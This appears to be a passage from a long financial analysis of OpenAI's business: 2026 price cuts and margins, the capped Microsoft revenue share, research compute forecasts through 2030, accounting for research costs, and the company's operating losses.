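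OpenAI cut the prices of its cheapest models steeply in 2026. The first row of this table is based on the 80% cut reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

| Model and date | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before July 30 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 30 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
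| GPT-6 Luna, September 22 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The price of written tokens fell by 92% in eight weeks, while prices for larger models fell more slowly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% in July and priced GPT-6 Sol at half its predecessor's rate or less. According to Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*, the company said in July that it was passing efficiency gains directly to customers. Passing on these gains helps sales but does not raise the margin.

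For work that customers pay for by the token, the margin is

1 − (cost per token ÷ price per token).

If a batch of tokens costs OpenAI 40 cents and sells for $1, the margin is 60%. If the cost falls to 20 cents and OpenAI halves the price to 50 cents, the margin is still 60%, but OpenAI has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. If it instead cuts the price by 80%, to 20 cents, the margin disappears. Revenue jumped in the third quarter despite the price cuts, so customers must have bought far more tokens, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how profitable the extra sales were.

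How much of a cost saving OpenAI can keep depends largely on competition. CBINews (2026), a Chinese technology site citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic soon matched the low price of GPT-6 Astra and that business customers were moving work to cheaper Chinese models. When every laboratory cuts its costs, they all have to cut prices too. A saving lasts longer if rivals cannot copy it, which explains why OpenAI keeps its inference methods secret.

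Heavier use can reduce OpenAI's margin on subscriptions. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since February 2023. If a subscriber's requests cost OpenAI $7 a month, the margin is 65%. If the cost per token then halves but the subscriber uses three times as many tokens, the requests cost $10.50 and the margin falls to 48%.

Token use has grown much faster than that in some cases. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that the average organization's use of reasoning tokens had grown about 320-fold in a year, from a very low base. Its developer platform handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and, according to Rolfes, 15 billion in the spring of 2026. Agents, which reread long files at every step, are also spreading quickly. Codex alone had 1.6 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI's coding and work products together had 20 million by mid-August, according to Sacra.

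OpenAI can keep savings on free users more easily than savings on paying customers, because it charges free users nothing and so has no price to cut. If the cost per token halves and free users use no more tokens than before, OpenAI saves half of what it spends on answering them. It can also limit how much they use or give them smaller models. I therefore expect cheaper inference to help OpenAI most on its free service and least on the developer platform, where prices are falling fastest.

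### Microsoft's share of revenue

OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, on top of what it pays for computing. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in the company since 2019. Under terms announced on April 27 in OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), the payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but with a limit on the total. The limit is $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence (Quartz, 2026).

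The Information reported that OpenAI could have owed as much as $135 billion without the cap, so the new deal saves it $97 billion. Rolfes put the uncapped payments at $108 billion to $135 billion and the saving at $70 billion to $97 billion. If *R* is OpenAI's total revenue over the period, in billions of dollars, the saving is

0.2 × *R* − 38.

The cap would save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion only if its total revenue reached $540 billion to $675 billion. If revenue grew only as fast as Apple's did after the iPhone, it would total about $400 billion from 2026 to 2030, and the cap would save $42 billion. The cap would therefore save OpenAI much less if it missed its targets, when it would need the money more.

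The $38 billion cap on OpenAI's payments also won't help for some time. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion of revenue. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, this year's $36 billion of revenue and the $105 billion forecast for 2027 leave $49 billion to go, so OpenAI would reach it in 2028, as Rolfes also expected. Until then, OpenAI keeps paying 20%, or about $7 billion for 2026.

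In return, OpenAI gave up payments from Microsoft of roughly 20% of the revenue from the Bing search engine and from OpenAI models sold through Microsoft's cloud. The $97 billion is $135 billion minus $38 billion, so it does not account for this loss. The companies have not disclosed what happens after 2030, when OpenAI expects its profits to begin.

### PitchBook's break-even margin

Rolfes calculated that OpenAI needs a gross margin of about 54% to break even in cash at $30 billion of revenue, and 42% at $100 billion. The note for PitchBook does not print a formula, but the values in its chart fit this one:

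cash flow = revenue × (gross margin − 37%) − $5 billion.

To break even, OpenAI then needs a gross margin of 37% plus $5 billion divided by revenue. The second term is 17 percentage points at $30 billion of revenue and 5 at $100 billion. If the margin is below 37%, each additional dollar of revenue increases the cash burn, which is why Rolfes concluded that OpenAI could not become profitable by growing at a 33% margin. At the 39% reported for the first quarter, it could in principle break even, but only with $250 billion of revenue.

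The 37% matches the sum of three costs that Rolfes estimated as shares of revenue: 20% for research and development, 12% for sales and administration, and 5% for Microsoft. The research figure is far too low for OpenAI now, since its accounts put research and development at 147% of revenue in 2025 and about 150% in the first quarter of 2026. With annualized first-quarter revenue and a 33% margin, the formula gives a cash burn of $5.9 billion a year, but OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in that quarter alone. The calculation therefore gives the margin at which OpenAI would break even if it spent far less on research.

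The 5% for Microsoft is also doubtful. It is roughly what the capped payments would average through 2030 if OpenAI meets its revenue targets, but OpenAI pays 20% until it reaches the cap and nothing afterwards. At 20%, the break-even margin on $30 billion of revenue rises from 54% to 69%. Once OpenAI has reached the cap, the break-even margin on $100 billion falls from 42% to 37%.

Rolfes's estimate that a paying user costs $78 to $89 a month to serve has a similar problem. It is close to OpenAI's total adjusted spending per subscriber per month in the quarter, including research, based on 55 million subscribers. The $3.5 billion cost of revenue comes to about $21 a month per subscriber, and even that includes the cost of serving developers.

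The April forecast implied roughly $100 billion of research compute in 2030, or 36% of $275 billion in revenue. With Rolfes's 12% for sales and administration, OpenAI would need a gross margin of 48% to cover both, before paying its researchers. At a margin of 52%, it would have about $10 billion left for researchers and everything else. At 67%, it would have about $51 billion. OpenAI also forecast $39 billion of positive cash flow for 2030, which would require a margin near the top of that range unless it delayed paying a large part of its bills.

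## Computing power for research

OpenAI planned to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, about as much as it expected to earn from customers that year. The February forecast put revenue at around $62 billion in 2027, and the Journal reported that sales would almost double to nearly $120 billion in 2028. Research compute is the largest cost in the forecast and the one OpenAI says it could cut.

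### What the money pays for

Most of the work on a new model happens before OpenAI trains the version it releases. Researchers test ideas, such as a different mix of training data, on small models. They drop most of these ideas and test the promising ones again on larger models. In the final training run, the model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts programming tasks and other exercises many times. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

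Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, as does using one model to generate training data for the next, so both need much the same computing as answering customers. A newer use is running AI agents that do research themselves by writing code, starting experiments and analyzing the results. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI wanted a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, so part of the $121 billion would presumably pay for running it.

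The best public estimate of the split covers 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training that year and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts actual research compute spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025.

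The largest of these was GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end.

All the final runs together came to 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The other 90% paid for experiments, generated data and models that OpenAI never released, but nobody has published a split among these. The assumption about "multiple years" has little effect on the final runs' share, which drops to 8% if OpenAI spread its research costs over three years.

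Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the share is about 12%.

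If final training runs took the same share as in 2024, they would account for about $12 billion of OpenAI's $121 billion in 2028. This is a rough guide because the share could rise or fall. It probably fell in 2025, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's total research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion. More reinforcement learning on released models would raise the share again, because Denain and Wu count that training as part of the final run.

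### The path from 2025 to 2030

No single public document gives research compute for every year, so the table below combines Epoch's estimates for past years with forecasts that the press reported in early 2026.

| Year | Research compute ($ billion) | Share of revenue | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 5 | 135% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 2025 | about 8 | 62% | half of OpenAI's cloud spending |
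| 2026 | 32 | 107% | February forecast |
| 2027 | about 65 | 105% | February forecast |
| 2028 | 121 | about 100% | the Journal's report |
| 2029 | slightly above 121 | – | digest of the Fast Company article |
| 2030 | roughly 100 | 36% | remainder of the $440 billion total |

The 2025 figure is based on two Epoch AI publications. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported cloud spending as $16.3 billion, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the year's computing roughly evenly between research and customers.

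The steep jump to $32 billion in 2026 fits other evidence. Adding the $14.1 billion that Sacra expected for inference gives $46 billion, close to the $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to spend on computing that year, according to Epoch AI. On these figures, research would have grown from half of OpenAI's computing to about 70% within a year.

These forecasts are now old. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's July presentation raised forecast spending on computing and infrastructure through 2030 to about $856 billion. No report has given the research share of that total. The current figure for 2028 could be well above $121 billion.

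OpenAI expects its spending on research compute to almost double in 2027 and again in 2028, stay flat in 2029, and then fall by almost a fifth in 2030. The fall is strange because OpenAI expects to have more money than ever that year. If spending stayed at its 2029 level, the positive cash flow forecast for 2030 would drop from $39 billion to about $17 billion, and if spending rose by 15%, the positive cash flow would disappear.

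Cheaper computing could explain some of the forecast drop in spending on research computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study of about 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost doubled, according to a summary on the website Human Progress. Each dollar therefore bought about 25% more performance every year. At that rate, $100 billion in 2030 would buy as much computing as $125 billion in 2029, so the amount of computing OpenAI uses for research would stay about the same.

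OpenAI could also use older research chips to serve customers, which would shift their cost to another budget line. Spending on research compute cannot double every year for long. Two more doublings after 2028 would bring it to $484 billion, about half of the world's current yearly investment in AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly $1 trillion.

These reasons explain why growth would slow, but not why it would stop in the year before OpenAI expects to bring in more cash than it spends. The projected cash flow for 2030 hardly changed when the projections for earlier years worsened, so OpenAI probably chose the 2030 figure first and set research spending in the last years to fit it. This is an inference, since no source describes how OpenAI built the forecast.

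### $121 billion in chips and gigawatts

In mid-October 2026 renting an H100 chip cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the conversion takes three steps:

1. One chip for one year costs $2.74 × 8,760 hours = $24,000.
2. $121 billion ÷ $24,000 = 5.04 million chips, running all year.
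3. Each chip needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network, so together they need 7.3 gigawatts.

The result depends as much on the second input, the rental price, as on the first. The median advertised price in the same week was $3.53, which would reduce the result to 3.9 million chips and 5.7 gigawatts. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do about two and a half times as much work as an H100 but cost far more to rent at short notice. Parekh reported that SpaceX cut its price for them in November from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per chip-hour.

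OpenAI mostly rents computing power through long contracts, which are cheaper. *The Growing Appetite of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a $300 billion contract with Oracle that includes 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. If the whole sum pays for that capacity over five years, a gigawatt costs $13.3 billion a year. Owning the equipment is cheaper still. Epoch AI estimated that a large American cloud company pays $8.5 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site, with construction costs spread over the site's life.

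| Price used | Cost of one gigawatt for a year | Capacity for $121 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell chips at $11 an hour | $46 billion | 2.6 GW |
| H100 chips at $2.74 an hour | $16.5 billion | 7.3 GW |
| Oracle contract over five years | $13.3 billion | 9.1 GW |
| Owning the site | $8.5 billion | 14.2 GW |

About 9 gigawatts is a reasonable central figure, because the contract price is the closest to what OpenAI would pay. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing for research and customers combined used 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1 gigawatt in 2026, according to *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025). OpenAI would need the equivalent of about nine such sites for research alone.

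Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, a major AI site, had just over 600 megawatts for its computing equipment in late 2025. All the AI computing in the world draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so 9 gigawatts for one company's research would be a sizeable share of today's total. That amount will be less extreme in 2028, because the power needs of the leading systems have doubled every year, according to Human Progress. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading system will need 9 gigawatts by 2030 and contain $200 billion of hardware. OpenAI plans to have that much power for research two years earlier, although it would be spread over many places.

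If one automated research agent occupies the equivalent of one H100, a million agents working around the clock would cost $24 billion a year at the same conversion rate, a fifth of the budget. The $12 billion for final runs would pay for about 1.45 million H100s for four months, at least fourteen times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

Computing prices in 2028 will differ from those in 2026. The Information reported in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* that prices were already falling in late November, when sellers had unsold Nvidia servers. Lower prices would give OpenAI more capacity for the same money or, if its contracts allow, the same capacity for less.

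### Why each advance costs more

Language models improve predictably with more computing, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that a model's error follows this rule, where *C* is the computing used to train it and *a* is a constant:

error = *a* × *C*^(−0.05)

Reducing the error by 10% then takes about 8 times as much computing. Reducing it by another 10% multiplies that by about 8 again, to about 68 times the original amount. The exponent is only illustrative, but under any rule of this form, each equal percentage reduction in error multiplies the computing required by the same factor.

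The computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Better chips offset a small part of this growth. The number of chips in leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. If computing per dollar rises 25% a year, a company with a constant budget would need more than nine years to increase its computing eightfold.

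OpenAI's recent gains have been faster. Its cloud spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, while its year-end computing capacity was about 4.5 times the previous year's, by Epoch AI's estimates. Part of the difference is timing, because a chip that arrives in December adds almost nothing to that year's bill. OpenAI also got about 40% more computing from each watt as it moved to Blackwell chips.

Better algorithms let a company reach the same quality with less computing. OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run by putting more effort into the later stages of training. Research compute still grew that year. A laboratory that finds a cheaper method can save the money or spend it on a stronger model, and while rivals are close behind, it has good reason to choose the stronger model.

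Competition also gives each model less time to earn back its cost. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion of revenue and $2 billion of gross profit while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development, including staff, in the four months before the launch. At half a billion dollars of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover that spending, but OpenAI replaced it after four.

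The result depends on which research is counted towards GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the months after the release of the previous reasoning model, o3, and left out earlier work that GPT-5 also relied on. But some of the $5 billion will also help later models. They compared frontier models to infrastructure that quickly loses value, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The cycle was shorter in autumn 2026, with about two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2.

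### What OpenAI would save by cutting

On paper, OpenAI could end its $85 billion cash burn in 2028 by cutting its $121 billion in research compute spending by 70%. Anthropic planned to spend roughly $30 billion on training that year, and matching that amount would save OpenAI about $91 billion. It is hard to argue that a laboratory needs to spend $121 billion to stay competitive when a rival with higher revenue planned to spend a quarter as much.

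Halving the budget would also save OpenAI more than it lost in the first year under almost any assumption. The cut would save about $60 billion. At a gross margin of 60%, in the middle of the range that OpenAI forecast, the company would have to lose $100 billion of sales that year to cancel the saving, and it expected total sales of only about $120 billion.

The result changes over several years if, for example, OpenAI halves its research compute from 2028 onwards and its revenue then stays at $120 billion instead of rising to about $180 billion in 2029 (a value between the forecasts for 2028 and 2030) and $275 billion in 2030.

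| Year | Cash flow in the February forecast ($ billion) | Saved on research | Gross profit lost | Cash flow after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | −85 | 60 | 0 | −25 |
| 2029 | −51 | 61 | 36 | −26 |
| 2030 | +39 | 50 | 93 | −4 |

OpenAI would burn $42 billion less over the three years, but it would no longer have positive cash flow in 2030 and would have a much smaller business afterwards. If revenue still grew as planned with half the research, cash flow would turn positive as early as 2029. Friar's statement that OpenAI could break even if it wanted to is therefore plausible for a year or two. Whether it could keep breaking even depends on how the cut would affect sales, and the table's figures for that effect are assumptions.

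The savings also depend on whether OpenAI can get rid of the chips. The company's public and reported pledges to suppliers exceed $1 trillion over five years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment*. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews, attributed the larger cash burn in 2026 mainly to computing contracts and hardware development.

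OpenAI could serve customers with the chips, but probably not with all of them. At a 60% margin, serving customers would cost about $48 billion in 2028, so half of the research capacity would be more than OpenAI needed to serve all its customers. It could sublet the rest, but it would probably lose money on every hour rented in a market like that of November 2026.

Some computing contracts are easier to leave than others. Parekh reported that Anthropic was returning chips it had rented from SpaceX, apparently with 90 days' notice. The terms of OpenAI's largest contracts are not public. If they resemble Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, OpenAI can cut back on computing power almost at will. However, lenders who finance a new data center usually want its tenant to commit for years.

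### How quickly customers leave

OpenAI described access to computing as "the strategic advantage that compounds across the entire system" when it announced its $122 billion funding round. It has also given assurances that it could spend less, but if computing power is its main advantage, a large cut would give up part of that advantage.

Developers react fastest, as GPT-6.2 Astra's small share of spending on OpenRouter showed. They can often switch models on such a service by changing one line of code.

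Consumers switch providers more slowly. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's share of the consumer market fell from around 90% in 2024 to between 60% and 70% in 2025, with Google's Gemini and Perplexity taking some of the lost share. ChatGPT's revenue and audience grew quickly over the same period, so OpenAI was losing share in a growing market, which is much less damaging than losing customers outright. Similarly, in autumn 2026, annualized revenue stopped growing for two months but did not fall.

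All this evidence comes from a period when OpenAI kept releasing models. It shows what happens when the company is behind for weeks or months, but it is weak evidence about the effects of two or three years of reduced research. Epoch AI's findings suggest that the effects would be worse over such a period. Models that anyone can download and run on a personal computer reach the level of the best commercial models in less than a year, so a laboratory that stopped improving would soon compete with free alternatives. Habit, stored conversations and business contracts would keep some customers using ChatGPT, but probably at lower prices.

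OpenAI might instead spend less and follow other companies. A company that learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip many failed experiments. It can also train on a rival's answers, as MiniMax did with more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude, according to Denain and Wu. If OpenAI kept a $12 billion budget for final runs but needed only as many experiments per run as MiniMax, its research compute would cost $51 billion in 2028. At Z.ai's ratio of experiments to final runs, it would cost $94 billion.

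That leaves a possible saving of $27 billion to $70 billion, a range too wide for planning. Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to show that followers need fewer experiments. Epoch AI adds that laboratories with little computing power often find efficient methods because they have to, while richer ones can test whether a method still works at large scale. A follower would also sell its models after competition had lowered the price.

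### If every laboratory slowed down

If OpenAI alone cut its research compute, it would risk falling behind its rivals. If every laboratory halved its research compute at the same time, OpenAI would save just as much and its models would lose less ground to competitors. Each laboratory might then be better off than in the race, but each would still gain by secretly spending more than the others. An agreement would therefore require a way to check how much computing everyone uses for research, which is difficult when the same chips can serve customers. Competition law would also make a private agreement risky without government backing.

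Halving research compute would save OpenAI about $50 billion in 2030, which equals the gross profit on $83 billion of sales at a 60% margin. A shared slowdown would therefore improve OpenAI's cash flow that year if it reduced revenue by less than 30% from the forecast $275 billion. In the example where OpenAI alone cuts research compute, revenue falls by 56%.

Much of the growth OpenAI expects has to come from work that current models cannot yet do reliably, and slower research would delay that growth. Revenue would then probably fall short of the forecast even if no competitor overtook OpenAI. Existing models would still spread to new customers, as most technologies do for years after they first work well. The main uncertainty here is how much of the forecast growth depends on better models and how much only on wider use, and no published data separate the two.

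The slowdown would also have to include the companies that publish their models for free, many of them Chinese. If only the leading American laboratories took part, the others could catch up within about a year and push prices down, and OpenAI would lose much of the benefit. A slowdown that included everyone looks considerably better for OpenAI's finances than a cut it made alone, because it would not lose customers to stronger rivals. But the slowdown would not release OpenAI from computing contracts it has already signed, and if all laboratories tried to return or sublet their chips at once, few companies would want them.

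## Profit with and without research costs

OpenAI told investors it expected a small operating profit in 2026 excluding research compute, but none until the 2030s with that compute included. It put the cost of research compute at $32 billion for 2026.

Zitron published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified the documents. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gave matching totals from the newspaper's own report.

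| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| General and administrative | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |
| Operating loss without research and development | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last row leaves out everything OpenAI books as research, including researchers' pay, while OpenAI's own measure leaves out only research compute. Sevilla and colleagues estimated research compute at $8.3 billion for 2025, so by OpenAI's measure it lost about $12.6 billion. Also excluding about $6 billion in share-based pay, the loss was $6.6 billion.

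OpenAI therefore had to improve its result by about $7 billion to show a small profit in 2026, or by about $13 billion if share-based pay counts as a cost. Its expected sales growth would have added about $12 billion of gross profit, of which Microsoft would have taken more than $3 billion. The rest could cover the smaller improvement if other costs hardly grew, but not the larger one, so the forecast profit probably leaves out share-based pay as well as research compute.

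### How accounting rules treat research

When a company buys a machine, it *capitalizes* the price, which means it records the machine as an asset and charges part of the price to each year of use. But US accounting rules require it to charge the full cost of research in the year it does the work, because it cannot know whether the research will lead to a product.

The accounting firm Deloitte says generative AI is essentially software for accounting purposes, and its treatment depends on how the company sells it. If customers receive the software itself, all development costs count as research until the product is technologically feasible, according to EisnerAmper, another accounting firm. Deloitte says products often reach that point shortly before release, so many companies have few costs left to capitalize.

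ChatGPT's model counts as internal-use software because users access it on computers that OpenAI controls and never receive a copy. Companies have to capitalize some of the development costs of such software, so OpenAI might spread the cost of a final training run over several years. The experiments before that run would still count as research. Since final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, this would not change its profit or loss much.

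FASB (2025), the board that sets US accounting standards, has revised the rules for internal-use software, effective from 2028. A company will have to capitalize costs once management has committed the money and completion is probable. Novel or unproven features can prevent capitalization until the company has resolved the uncertainty, and a new frontier model has many such features. Training data bought for a research project also counts as a research expense unless the company has another future use for it, according to the accounting firm Crowe.

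OpenAI does seem to record nearly all its research spending as an immediate expense. Its accounts for 2025 include $19.2 billion in research costs, more than the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated it spent on research and development that year.

Spreading the costs would have reduced the loss without removing it. Suppose OpenAI had charged half of each year's research and development immediately and the other half the following year. The charge for 2025 would have been half of 2024's $7.8 billion plus half of 2025's $19.2 billion, or $13.5 billion. The operating loss would have fallen from $20.9 billion to $15.2 billion, and OpenAI would have carried $9.6 billion of research and development costs over into 2026.

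This method makes a company look more profitable while its spending grows, because each year's charge includes lower costs from earlier years. Once spending levels off, the charge rises to match it. Two years may also be too long for a model. CBIZ's *Determining Useful Lives of AI Assets* defines an asset's useful life as the period over which the company expects it to bring economic benefits, and says technological progress can shorten it. GPT-5, for example, was OpenAI's main model for four months.

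### The argument that each model pays for itself

Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both argued that AI models are more profitable than their companies' results suggest. They say each model earns enough to cover its own development, but the company spends more than the surplus on a bigger successor.

A hypothetical company shows how this can happen. It spends one year developing each model and sells it during the next. Each model earns a gross profit of twice its development cost. Development costs triple with each new model up to the third, then stay the same. The company has no other costs.

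| Year | Gross profit from the model on sale ($ billion) | Cost of developing the next model | Result for the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | +9 |
| 5 | 18 | 9 | +9 |

All the models succeed, yet the company loses $5 billion over the first three years. It makes its first yearly profit in year 4, as soon as the next model costs no more than the one before, and that year's profit is larger than the earlier losses combined.

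If *r* is a model's gross profit divided by its development cost, and *g* is the cost of the next model divided by the cost of this one, then

result for the year = (*r* − *g*) × development cost of the model on sale.

With *r* = 2 and *g* = 3, the company loses money. If costs grew by only half each time, *g* would be 1.5 and the company would make a profit. But if *r* is below 1, it loses money even when costs stop growing, and larger models increase the loss. Altman and Amodei's whole argument therefore depends on *r* being above 1.

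OpenAI's forecast follows a similar path, with research compute roughly doubling in 2027 and 2028 and then leveling off in 2029, but it still shows no profit in 2029. If revenue grows by the same percentage in 2029 as in 2030, it will be around $180 billion in 2029. At a 60% margin, gross profit would be $108 billion, less than the $121 billion planned for research compute in 2028. So OpenAI does not appear to expect its 2028 research to pay for itself within twelve months.

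### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, using press reports and statements by OpenAI and its staff. OpenAI does not publish revenue by model, so they counted all its sales between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, including sales of older models. Monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion in December. They used an average of about $1.5 billion a month, which gives $6 billion for the four months.

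They then estimated the cost of running the business over the same period:

- **Inference:** about $4 billion, for free and paying users together.
- **Staff:** about $1 billion. They assigned 40% of employees' pay to running the products and 60% to research, on the assumption that staff time divides like computing.
- **Sales and marketing:** $0.5 billion, without the computing for free users.
- **Legal, office and administrative costs:** $0.2 billion.

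Subtracting only inference costs left a gross margin of about 30%. In a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs, 90% of results fell between 25% and 45%. After other running costs, the margin was about −5%, with a range from −30% to 10%, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs. Paying Microsoft its share of about $1.2 billion then resulted in a loss.

The 30% figure is based on OpenAI's reported 33% margin for the whole of 2025. Sevilla and colleagues applied that margin to GPT-5's share of the year's revenue to calculate the cost of inference, then added a little for other equipment. They did not measure what GPT-5 itself cost to run, so it could have been more or less profitable than the older models sold beside it.

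GPT-5 did not recover its development cost before OpenAI replaced it. Its gross profit of roughly $2 billion covered about 40% of the $5 billion that Sevilla and colleagues counted as research and development spending in the four months before its launch.

The audited accounts, published months later, imply a worse result. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that about 35% of the year's research and development spending fell in the period before the launch. Applying that share to the $19.2 billion in the accounts gives $6.7 billion, of which GPT-5 recovered about 30%. In the formula above, *r* is then between 0.3 and 0.4.

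The result improves over a longer period. Sevilla and colleagues added GPT-5.2, which made about $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months. This brought the models' combined gross profit to about $4 billion, against more than $7 billion of development costs, and the researchers thought another three months might close the gap. GPT-5 therefore lost money partly because OpenAI replaced it so quickly.

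Comparing each year's gross profit with the previous year's research spending avoids having to divide research among models. According to the accounts, OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.6 billion, or 71% of its 2024 research and development spending. If revenue in 2026 is $36 billion and the gross margin stays at the first quarter's 39%, gross profit will be $14 billion, or 73% of the 2025 spending. Covering all of that spending would require a 53% margin, about what OpenAI had planned for the year. These gross profit figures probably leave out most of the cost of free users, so the true ratios are lower.

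On this evidence, OpenAI's models have not yet paid for themselves, though they come much closer over a year than over four months. The argument may still hold for other companies or for later models. Leveling off research spending would have reduced OpenAI's 2025 loss but not eliminated it.

### Research as a permanent cost

Critics of the argument say a laboratory can never stop paying for research, because customers move to better models within months. If so, research compute is more like rent than the price of a building, and a profit that excludes it is no guide to what shareholders will eventually earn.

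OpenAI's forecast supports much of this objection. It includes roughly $100 billion of research compute in 2030, just when the company expects to stop burning cash. OpenAI never plans to operate without research compute, so its profit measure that excludes this compute describes a business it does not plan to run. The measure is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether OpenAI could afford any research spending, since it could not if it were unable to make a profit even without research compute.

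But a permanent cost does not have to grow as fast as revenue. The invented company pays $9 billion for a new model every year and is profitable from year 4. In OpenAI's forecast, research compute falls from 107% of revenue in 2026 to 36% in 2030. Some of the research behind each model also helps with later models.

Sevilla and colleagues also give reasons why laboratories might profit despite competition. An industry with only a few suppliers can keep prices high, and laboratories can specialize. A laboratory might gain a lead through a secret method or more computing power. Models that keep learning from a customer's work would be harder to replace, because the customer would lose what the old model had learned.

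However, rivals' revenue is growing too, and they can spend it on research. If each laboratory has to match the others, research costs could rise along with revenue, and growth alone would never produce a profit. OpenAI's heavy price cuts in 2026 suggest that a market in which a few suppliers earn comfortable profits is some way off. The critics therefore seem right that research is a running cost. The forecast depends on how large that cost must be in 2030, which is much less certain.

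Sevilla and colleagues mention Uber as a company whose investors accepted years of losses, but Uber's losses were much smaller than OpenAI's. Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI had operating losses of $35.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Reported figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss range from $8 billion to $38.5 billion. The best measure of the business's performance is the operating loss of $20.9 billion. This is the amount by which $34 billion of costs exceeded revenue, and it equaled 160% of revenue, down from 237% in 2024, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026).

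The $38.5 billion net loss is so large mainly because of how OpenAI used to be owned. Before the company changed its legal form in 2025, investors held interests they could convert into shares. As OpenAI's valuation rose, accounting rules required it to record the higher value of these interests as a debt to investors, although no cash left the company.

Zitron put the resulting charge at $41.6 billion, including a smaller item for warrants (rights to buy shares). The Financial Times, cited by ProPakistani, put it at roughly $30 billion. The accounts assign $21.8 billion of the $60.4 billion total net loss to other owners, so the newspaper may have counted only the part of the charge attributed to OpenAI itself.

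The $8 billion figure, also from the Financial Times, leaves out this charge, as well as share-based pay and computing that Microsoft supplied as credits. It understates what the business costs, because OpenAI used that computing and would have to pay for the same amount once the credits ran out.

In 2026 OpenAI's losses have grown every quarter. The following table puts the two versions of each loss side by side.

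| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Adjusted operating loss | Share-based pay | Operating loss | Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
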